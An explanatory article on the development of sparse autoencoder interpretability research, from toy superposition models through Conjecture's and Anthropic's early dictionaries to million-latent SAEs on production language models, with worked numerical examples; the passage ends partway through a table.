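# From Toy Superposition Models to Million-Feature Dictionaries: Ideas, Engineering and Scale in Sparse Autoencoder Research

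## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and four kinds of progress

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its components do. In 2022 researchers were working with artificial networks that stored five properties of their input in two dimensions. By mid-2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs with tens of millions of units on their own production AI models. That growth came partly from new ideas and partly from old mathematics, training tricks and computing power, though it is hard to establish how much each contributed.

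### Inside a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, and a 2026 review of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes their standard layout. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vector through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a prediction. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. Every layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *Talking Heads* studied two language models and found earlier layers writing into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers then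 read.

An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token. Researchers can take activations from the residual stream or from inside an MLP layer. A simple MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to make it longer, replaces every negative number with zero (called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer whose residual stream has 128 numbers per token and whose MLP layer has 512 neurons.

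Individual neurons are usually poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues point to a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When that neuron fires, one of these is probably present, but the activation alone doesn't show which.

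### The superposition hypothesis

The usual solution starts from the claim that the meaningful units are directions, and that neurons are only some of the possible directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the familiar example of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Gender and royalty behave like directions that can be added and removed. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. This definition is loose, and Elhage and colleagues tried three working definitions of a feature and warned against settling on any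 of them too early.

A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, its neighbours appear slightly active too. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from nearly all tokens, because overlapping features are then seldom active together. Many features of language are sparse. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people whose names must occur less than once in a million tokens.

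The toy networks show that superposition can happen, because the experimenters chose the features and could check how the networks stored them. Nobody has a list of the features in a production model to check against. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that the theory of superposition was useful in practice but still not well tested.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Ordinary training therefore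 favours a neuron that responds to two features, even though no features are in superposition. Because of this argument and their experiments, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to build language models whose neurons each respond to one feature and decomposed trained models instead.

### The sparse autoencoder

Decomposing a trained model means recovering the feature directions from its activations alone. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning, and the set of learned directions is the dictionary. Without a further constraint, the problem has no unique answer, because there are more feature strengths to find than numbers in each activation. Sparsity makes the problem solvable by limiting the search to combinations that produce the activation using very few directions.

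An SAE is a cheap approximate way of doing this. It has one wide hidden layer, whose units are called latents. (Anthropic's papers call them "features", which blurs the difference between what the SAE learned and what the model represents.) The encoder turns an activation $x$ into latent activations $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ into a rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

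$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. The researcher really wants to minimise L0, the average number of latents active on a token, but a count changes in whole steps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, so the L1 penalty replaces it. Gao and colleagues describe how this penalty pulls every latent activation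 towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Training could also shrink the latent activations to lower the penalty and lengthen the directions to compensate, so the basic recipe fixes the length of every direction at one.

In an example small enough to work by hand, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with $b_{\text{pre}}$ at zero and $b_{\text{enc}}$ at −0.5 for every latent. The input is the activation (2, 0.3).

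| Latent | Direction | Before ReLU | Latent activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.2 − 0.24 − 0.5 = −1.94 | 0 |

One latent is active, so this token counts as 1 in the L0 average. The reconstruction is 1.5 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0), and its squared error is 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the L1 penalty is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the loss is 0.34 + 0.75 = 1.09.

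If $b_{\text{enc}}$ were zero instead, the latent activations would be 2, 0.3 and 0, the reconstruction would be exact, and the loss would be the penalty alone, 0.5 × 2.3 = 1.15. At $\lambda$ = 0.5, the sparser, less accurate encoder therefore has the lower loss. At $\lambda$ = 0.1, its loss is 0.49, while the accurate encoder's is 0.23. The constant sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy, and Templeton and colleagues admit that they do not know the right weight.

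The same three directions also show why sparsity matters. If the features behind latents 1 and 3 are both present with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) + (−0.6, −0.8) = (0.4, −0.8). Before ReLU, latents 1 and 3 are each 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and latent 2 is −1.3, so no latent fires and the SAE detects neither feature. Three directions can share two dimensions only if their features are rarely present together.

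### How large the dictionaries became

The largest SAE on the one-layer model had 131,072 latents. Less than eight months later, Templeton and colleagues trained one with 33.6 million, exactly 256 times as many, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. OpenAI followed within weeks with a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a smaller SAE, with 2.1 million latents, on the newer GPT-4o.

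| Date | Work | Network studied | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | Toy networks | 5 features in 2 dimensions (no SAE) |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 latents |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 to 33,554,432 latents |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million latents |
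| June 2025 | *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o | 2.1 million latents |

These sizes count every latent, but many SAEs contain dead latents, which never fire over a long stretch of data, often 10 million tokens. About 65% of the latents in the largest Claude dictionary were dead, against 7% in the GPT-4 one. That leaves roughly 12 million live latents in the Claude dictionary and 15 million in the GPT-4 one, so the Claude dictionary is larger in total but has fewer live latents.

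### Four kinds of contribution

A *new idea* changes what researchers look for or how they pose the problem. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, for example, suggested that the vector of a word with several meanings may be a superposition of separate vectors, one for each meaning. If so, researchers who want to understand the word's vector need to find the vectors that make it up. Elhage and colleagues call this the earliest reference they know of to superposition in artificial neural networks. Their own paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, is a borderline case, because they write that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and claim only to demonstrate directly that it occurs. It probably still counts as a new idea, because it presented a suspected phenomenon as a defined problem and listed three ways to approach it: build models without superposition, find the directions afterwards by dictionary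 learning, or combine the two.

A *borrowed method* is an existing technique from elsewhere that researchers apply to language models. One example is TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents directly, so no L1 penalty is needed. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey published TopK in 2013, and Gao and colleagues later used it on GPT-4.

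The SAE itself is harder to classify. Dictionary learning was decades old, and Bricken and colleagues call their own version of it weak. They chose it partly because a stronger algorithm might extract features from the activations that the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE resembles one of the model's own MLP layers and should have about the same power. This argument about what counts as finding a feature did not come from the dictionary learning methods they borrowed.

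A *training fix* changes the initialisation, the loss or the optimisation so that an existing method works better. Resampling, as used by Bricken and colleagues, is a clear example. At set points in training, they found the latents that had stopped firing and restarted them on inputs the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues' choice of starting weights is a less clear example because it adapts an old practice. Autoencoder builders have long tied the encoder to the decoder, so that both use the same directions throughout training. Bricken and colleagues rejected this practice because their encoders did better when free to differ. Gao and colleagues tied the two only at the start and then let them diverge.

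*Scale and infrastructure* covers more compute, data and latents, and the software that makes them usable. For their largest SAE, Gao and colleagues split the work 512 ways and wrote special routines that skip the arithmetic for inactive latents. They report that a naive implementation can be ten times slower at the largest sizes. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from compute, are harder to classify. They help a team spend a large budget well, but they are also a borrowed method because SAE researchers took them from language-model training.

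### Estimating a contribution's share

The most direct test is ablation, which means removing one component from the training recipe, training again and comparing the results. When Gao and colleagues left out every measure against dead latents, up to 90% of latents died. They attribute most of the improvement to two fixes, tied initialisation and an extra loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining error.

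Ablation is misleading when components interact. If either of two fixes would solve most of a problem alone, removing one at a time makes both look unimportant. Bricken and colleagues did not run rigorous ablations because they had made their changes at different stages of the project and the changes affected one another. A component's importance also varies between versions of the recipe. Resampling mattered a good deal in October 2023, but by April 2024 Anthropic's researchers had dropped it, and under 1% of their latents were dead at the end of training, according to their Transformer Circuits Thread. Ablation also can't measure the contribution of an idea like superposition, because a recipe without it would not be an SAE recipe.

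Equivalent compute puts different improvements on one scale by measuring each by the computing power needed to produce the same gain. Gao and colleagues use a version of it to evaluate a trained SAE. When they replaced activations in GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On this scale, a change to the SAE that raised the figure to 20% would count as a doubling of compute.

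The conversion depends heavily on the measure used. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, which is the share of the damage it avoids relative to setting the activations to zero. The conversion rate also changes with size, because TopK's lead over the L1 penalty widens as dictionaries grow, so a comparison on small SAEs would undervalue TopK. Both measures track faithful reconstruction, which is not the same as interpretability. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and reveal nothing about its structure.

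Author-contribution statements show roughly how the work was divided. Templeton and colleagues list five areas of technical groundwork: a system for managing jobs on the computing cluster, infrastructure for large training runs, the machine learning itself, and two sets of interfaces. Only one of the five concerns the learning algorithm. The list is decent evidence of where the effort went, but much weaker evidence of what improved the results. In the GPT-4 paper's statement, Leo Gao's work on code, parallelism and scaling experiments takes up a paragraph, while Gabriel Goh's proposal to use TopK takes up a few words, though a good suggestion can take little time to make. The statements also don't record hours, and they include little about approaches that failed.

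The last test is whether someone could have taken the step earlier. Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned sparse dictionaries from images in 1996, TopK dates from 2013, and in 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer, though without looking for more directions than dimensions. The methods needed for a small SAE therefore existed well before *Toy Models* appeared in September 2022. Soon afterwards the AI safety company Conjecture published its interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which recovered known features from artificial data with a plain L1 autoencoder. In 2023 two groups separately applied the method to small language models: Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Conjecture's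 researchers had needed only toy data and a small six-layer transformer, so a shortage of computing power does not explain the delay. A better explanation is that no one had yet stated the problem.

This reasoning relies on hindsight, since steps look easy once someone has taken them. The near-simultaneous discovery is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Conjecture's researchers cite Anthropic's results as their motivation, which means both groups were responding to the same paper. And before about 2020, there were few language models whose internals anyone urgently wanted to understand, so part of the delay may have had nothing to do with ideas.

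## Toy models and the first sparse autoencoders, 2022–2023

*Toy Models of Superposition* studied superposition in networks small enough to draw on paper. Elhage and colleagues invented the features, trained a network to pass them through fewer dimensions than there were features, and examined how the network represented each one. The first SAE experiments instead started with activations in which features were already superposed and tried to recover them.

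### The toy network

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list to $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction that stores feature $i$. The dot product of $W_i$ and $W_j$ gives the amount by which feature $j$ leaks into the output for feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the experimenters choose:

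$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

In the best-known experiment, five features of differing importance have to pass through two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues changed only the sparsity and got three different arrangements. The last column of the table shows the share of inputs with two or more features present, among inputs with at least one. This share depends only on the sparsity.

| Sparsity | What the trained network does | Inputs with two or more features |
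|---|---|---|
| 0% | Stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three | 100% |
| 80% | Stores four features as two pairs, each pair pointing in opposite directions, and drops the least important | 39% |
| 90% | Stores all five as a pentagon | 20% |

### Interference in the pentagon

Suppose the five directions have length one and sit 72° apart. The dot product of any two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the rest. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, and $b$ is zero, the five values before ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. Feature 1 comes out correctly, but its two neighbours come out at 0.31 instead of 0, so the squared error is 2 × 0.31² ≈ 0.19.

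If the five features are equally important and each appears alone equally often, a network that stores two and drops three has an average error of 0.6, because the error is 1 whenever a dropped feature appears. Storing four features as two opposite pairs reduces the average to 0.2. When one member of a pair is present, the other receives a value of −1, which ReLU sets to zero, so the four stored features are reconstructed perfectly and all the error comes from the dropped one. The pentagon's error of 0.19 is only slightly lower.

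The bias widens the gap. With $b$ at −0.1 and directions with a squared length of 1.1, feature 1 still comes out at 1, but its neighbours fall to 0.24 and the error drops to about 0.12. Elhage and colleagues found this adjustment in their trained pentagons, which have a slight negative bias and directions rescaled to make up for it.

Without ReLU, the two values of −0.81 would also count as errors, and the pentagon's error would be 1.5, far more than the error from dropping three features. This is why a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

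The pentagon can fail badly when features appear together. It handles neighbours fairly well. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, each comes out at 1.31 and the other outputs are zero. But if features 1 and 3 are present at strength 1, their directions partly cancel, and their sum points exactly along the direction of feature 2. With $b$ at zero again, the outputs for features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.19, 0.62 and 0.19, so the largest output is for a feature that is absent. The squared error is 1.69, about nine times the error for a single feature. If all five features are present at equal strength, they cancel completely and every output is zero.

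Sparsity makes these failures tolerable by making them rare. Elhage and colleagues write the loss as a sum over the number of features present:

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{n} S^{\,n-k}\,(1-S)^{k}\,L_k$$

$L_k$ is the loss on inputs with exactly $k$ active features. As $S$ approaches 1, the terms for two or more features shrink much faster than the term for one. With five features at 99% sparsity, only about 2% of the non-empty inputs contain more than one. The loss therefore depends almost entirely on how well the network handles features one at a time, which it does well with the pentagon arrangement.

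### What carried over to larger toys

Networks switch abruptly from dropping a feature to superposing it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with two features in one dimension, where the network can keep only the first, keep only the second, or store them in opposite directions and lose the ability to represent both at once. They calculated the exact loss of each option and found that the best option changes where two loss curves cross, and trained networks switched in the same way.

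With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features sorted themselves into small geometric groups. To measure this, Elhage and colleagues defined the fraction of a dimension that feature $i$ gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The hat means the direction is rescaled to length one. In the pentagon the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² = 2.5, so each feature gets ⅖ of a dimension. Each feature in an opposite pair gets ½. In the larger network the values clustered at these fractions and a few others, such as ⅔ for triangles and ¾ for tetrahedra.

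This geometry is the least secure part of the paper. Elhage and colleagues thought it might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly a quirk of their set-up. Their group later found it less stable than it had looked. *Circuits Updates* (May 2023), a set of informal research notes from Anthropic, describes how the shapes depend on how many features compete for space and how long training lasts.

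Two other results matter more for dictionary learning. The first is that networks can compute with superposed features as well as store them. A network needs two ReLU neurons to compute the absolute value of one feature cleanly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features without sharing. Given 100 sufficiently sparse features, a 40-neuron network computed useful approximations of the absolute values of more than 40 of them. If large models do the same, the features in an MLP layer are part of the model's computation, and listing them would help explain what the layer does.

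The second is a limit on the number of features. Elhage and colleagues used a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a shorter one. At a fixed sparsity $S$, the number of dimensions $m$ has to grow at least in proportion to $-n(1-S)\log(1-S)$, where $n$ is the number of features. The number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even though a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many almost perpendicular directions. When features become ten times rarer, going from 99% to 99.9% sparsity, the limit on features per dimension rises more than sixfold. Nobody knew how rare the features of a language model were, so researchers could not use the bound to decide how large a dictionary to build.

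If two features, $a$ and $b$, are positively correlated and the network has room for only one direction, it stores their combination, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and discards the difference. No dictionary, however large, can then separate $a$ from $b$, because the activation no longer contains the information.

### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways to deal with superposition, one of which was to build models without it. In their toy networks, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations eliminated superposition but increased the loss. They also suggested mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of neurons on each token and so can have more neurons for the same computation. Anthropic's team abandoned this approach in 2023, once it had reason to think that ordinary training produces polysemantic neurons even without superposition.

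Another approach was to leave the model alone and find its feature directions afterwards by dictionary learning. This avoids harming the model's performance, but Elhage and colleagues saw several difficulties. Nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and training doesn't push the model to make its features easy to separate. The computation would also be enormous. For a large language model, they imagined decomposing a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, using a dictionary perhaps a thousand times wider than the layer. They called this a "major engineering challenge" and said it was unlike the distributed training that AI companies were already set up to do.

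The hybrid approach was to reduce superposition a little and then apply dictionary learning to what was left. The small reduction should barely increase the loss, because a trained model has roughly the amount of superposition that minimises it, and the loss curve is flat near a minimum.

By May 2023 Anthropic had settled on dictionary learning. Informal experiments had convinced its researchers that superposition had no quick solution, and they were building infrastructure for a large, systematic study. They hoped either to find superposition in real models or to learn that dictionary learning was the wrong tool.

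### What the field borrowed

Compressed sensing recovers a sparse list using the matrix that compressed it. Interpretability researchers don't know this matrix, because it contains the feature directions they are looking for. Finding the matrix and the sparse lists together is an older problem called sparse coding, or dictionary learning, and neuroscientists developed much of it. In 1997 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, following up their work on images, asked whether the brain's first visual area represents what the eye sees using more directions than the input has dimensions, with only a few active at a time. They treated neurons as the sparse code for an image, whereas in language models the neurons hold the compressed signal from which the sparse code has to be recovered.

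The classic algorithms alternate between two steps. They hold the dictionary fixed and search for the few directions that best rebuild each example, then hold those choices fixed and improve the dictionary. An SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, which takes much less compute but is less powerful. That design was also old. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) credits 2011 work by Andrew Ng and others and the 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey that introduced TopK.

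Researchers had also already applied sparse coding to language. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proposed that word vectors in general, not only those of ambiguous words, are sparse combinations of a large set of "atoms of discourse". Gabriel Goh, who later suggested TopK for GPT-4, extended the idea to other kinds of vectors. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues learned a single dictionary for all the residual stream layers of a transformer and, according to Anthropic's notes, found many interpretable features.

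It is less clear that this work led to *Toy Models*. An early version of the paper traces the superposition hypothesis to puzzles about polysemantic neurons. The passage crediting Arora and colleagues with priority appears in a later revision, which also cites experiments done after the paper first appeared. The two lines of thought probably developed separately, and *Toy Models* brought the older mathematics to people who had come to the problem by studying neurons.

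### Known features, then a real model

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture became the first group to try SAEs after *Toy Models*. They generated artificial activations from 512 known features, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about five features, with random strengths. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and some pairs more likely to occur together. They then trained plain L1 autoencoders on the activations and compared the learned directions with the true ones.

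Their score is the mean max cosine similarity. For each true feature $F_g$ out of $G$, it takes the closest learned direction $D_j$ and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_j\,\cos(D_j, F_g)$$

A perfect dictionary scores 1, while 512 random directions in this space would score about 0.2. The score doesn't depend on the order of the learned directions, and extra directions don't lower it. This is convenient, but it also means that duplicates and junk aren't penalized.

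The autoencoders recovered the true features almost completely when the L1 penalty was within a roughly tenfold range. This slightly surprised the Conjecture team, who had thought that an autoencoder might reconstruct the activations well using the wrong directions. That did happen when the penalty was too weak, so low reconstruction error did not prove that an autoencoder had found the true features, even on artificial data. Recovery stayed nearly complete with up to eight times as many latents as true features, although larger dictionaries needed a stronger penalty.

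A language model's true features are unknown, so the team looked for indirect signs that the settings were right. On artificial data, dead latents began to appear once the dictionary had more latents than there were features. Both parts of the loss stayed roughly level over the range of penalties that worked. Dictionaries of different sizes also agreed with one another when they were correct, because they had found the same features, whereas incorrect dictionaries could differ in many ways.

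These signs were inconclusive for the MLP layers of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. Even the largest dictionary, with 102,400 latents, had no dead latents. Taken at face value, this implied more than 400 features per dimension of the model's 256-dimensional residual stream, but a dictionary can also lack dead latents because its latents are fitting noise. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, so dictionaries of different sizes were mostly learning different things. This low agreement is a good reason to discount the estimate of the number of features, which the team itself called very weak and tentative.

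A few months later, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* attributed the mismatch to "severely undertrained" autoencoders. To address this, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Minor sparse coding update*, cut the model's residual stream from 256 dimensions to 16, which left an MLP layer of 64 neurons. They also made the artificial data harder by using eight true features per dimension instead of two. The results from the model and the artificial data now looked much more alike. Very tentatively, they estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label.

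Sharkey and colleagues listed their labels for a random sample of 31 latents, and the list is more informative than the estimate. Some latents have specific labels, such as Greek letters, the full stop after "Mr" or "Dr", or the 9 in dates from the 1900s. Six are polysemantic or possibly so, and one may be dead. Others have labels that join two unrelated things, such as the word "rational" and the concept of a terrorist. Most of the latents had recognisable triggers, but some do not seem to be single features.

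Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers rebuilt the experiment. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the artificial-data result with public code, and mentions further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* then reproduced the language-model result with 32 residual dimensions. In a comment on Conjecture's first report, Tristan Hume wrote that Anthropic had already been working on very similar autoencoders, with more attention to making the training robust.

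Anthropic's researchers preferred SAEs in principle, but in practice they found them more fragile than classical dictionary learning and more sensitive to their settings. They also tried to work out how many features to look for by treating the question as a compression problem. A larger dictionary takes more information to describe, but it allows sparser activations, which take less, so the total might be lowest at the true number of features. They tested this with a classical algorithm on artificial 32-dimensional data, and the best trade-off between total information and error fell at the true number. They wrote that a similar result on real activations would be significant evidence that "real features" exist.

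### Dictionaries for Pythia

In September 2023 Huben and colleagues trained SAEs on existing language models rather than small custom-built ones. They mainly used the residual streams of two openly available models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Lee Sharkey was a co-author, and the paper cites Conjecture's report as its motivation. Their dictionaries had between half and eight times as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions, which meant 256 to 4,096 latents for the smaller model.

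The paper's main advance was in measurement. Where Conjecture's team had labelled latents by hand, Huben and colleagues used an automated interpretability score that OpenAI researchers had published that year. GPT-4 read five short passages on which a latent fired strongly and wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on ten new passages, half of them chosen because the latent fired strongly there and half at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For the first five latents in one early-layer dictionary, the scores were:

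| GPT-4's explanation (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

These scores averaged about 0.3, which is low in absolute terms. The case for SAEs rested on comparison with other sets of directions: single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis (perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most) and independent component analysis, or ICA (directions along which the values look least like a bell curve). SAE latents scored well above all of these in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Huben and colleagues suggest that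 SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that the score may undervalue latents that are easier to understand from their effect on the output than from the text that activates them.

Dictionary size made little difference to the interpretability scores. Even dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions beat the alternatives, and larger ones mainly explained more of the activation. A dictionary with half as many latents as dimensions cannot represent more features than dimensions, so its gain in interpretability must come from sparsity rather than extra directions. The scores therefore show that sparse directions are easier to explain than other kinds, but they are only weak evidence of superposition, in which the model packs thousands of features into hundreds of dimensions.

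Interventions provided separate evidence. In one test, the model had to predict Bob's name in a sentence where Alice gives something to Bob, and the researchers edited its activations to make it predict a different name. They needed fewer and smaller edits with SAE latents than with principal components. Another latent fired on certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" next. Two other latents handled the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". Nobody could say whether these were three features or one feature split into three, and this left the right dictionary size unclear.

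The reconstructions lost a lot of information. When Huben and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so its predictions became much worse. They also varied the L1 penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition. Researchers had hoped to find a sharp signal in a real model, but the smooth trade-off doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's result on artificial data, which came from varying the number of latents as well as the penalty.

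### What kept the dictionaries small

Researchers already had enough computing power to train larger SAEs. Huben and colleagues trained each of theirs in under an hour on a single A40, a professional graphics card. Using ten times as many latents and ten times as much data would have taken roughly a hundred times the computation, or about four days on the same card. Conjecture had already trained a dictionary of 102,400 latents in 2022, but had no sign that the latents were the right ones.

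Training problems limited dictionary size more than computing power did, since larger dictionaries would have had more dead latents. In the residual stream, Huben and colleagues could make a dictionary at least four times as wide as the activation before latents began to die. In MLP layers, they often could not even match the activation's width. One MLP dictionary had twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, but fewer than half fired often enough to score, which left fewer usable directions than neurons. Many latents died even with the L1 penalty set to zero, so the penalty was not the only cause. Huben and colleagues' explanation was that MLP activations leave much of their space empty, and a latent that drifts into the empty part gets stuck there. Separate encoder and decoder weights kept more latents alive, and the team planned to restart dead ones in future work.

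These early dictionaries were also limited by how little data they were trained on. Conjecture's autoencoders were trained on about 15 million activations, and those of Huben and colleagues on between 5 and 50 million. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens turns up only about 15 times in 15 million, which is very little to learn a direction from. Dictionaries trained on so little text could find features for apostrophes and legal terms, but had almost no chance of finding features for the obscure people that Elhage and colleagues had used to argue that models contain very many features. Finding those would require training at a larger scale. Conjecture's team feared that if there really were hundreds of features per dimension, finding them in the largest models could take more computing power than training the models had. Huben and colleagues reported that their method used orders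 of magnitude less computing power than the original training, but they were fitting only a few thousand latents and did not try to find every feature.

Researchers had an architecture, a loss function and at least one plausible treatment for dead latents, but they lacked a way to tell when a dictionary was good. Every test of correctness that worked on artificial data gave ambiguous results on language models. The automated score was the best substitute available, and it gave no reason to prefer a dictionary with 4,096 latents to one with 256.

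## The one-layer language model of October 2023

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on far more data than earlier groups had used, but took the data from a much simpler language model. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 8,000 times in their 8 billion activations, compared with about 15 times in Conjecture's data.

The language model had one attention layer followed by one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, which is a large amount for such a small model. They hoped that a small model would have few enough features to be covered by a dictionary that took little compute to train, and that long training would make those features cleaner. Having one layer also made latents easier to check. After the MLP layer, the model only has to convert the residual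 stream into logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. The team could therefore calculate almost directly which tokens a latent makes more likely. However, a layer whose output feeds so directly into the logits is unusually likely to represent features as directions. Bricken and colleagues accepted that their results might not carry over to deeper models, and took some reassurance from the parallel work on Pythia.

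"Towards Monosemanticity" reports on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and studies one with 4,096 in detail. In that dictionary, 168 latents never fired in 100 million tokens and another 292 fired less than once per million tokens. The analysis excludes both groups, leaving 3,636 latents to interpret.

### Why the team stopped trying to prevent superposition

Before settling on dictionary learning, Anthropic's researchers spent a long time trying to build models without superposition. They expected these models to perform badly but be easy to interpret. One of them, Brian Chen, trained models in which neurons usually fired alone, which rules out superposition, and found that the neurons still responded to several unrelated things. He then devised the counterexample with one on-off neuron and four equally likely features, A to D, to explain why.

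A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so the loss is ln 3 when it guesses among three equally likely tokens and ln 2 when it guesses between two. The table compares the two earlier options with a neuron that never fires. Its last column shows what happens if training instead minimises the squared error between the predicted probabilities and targets of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others.

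| Neuron fires on | Average language-model loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
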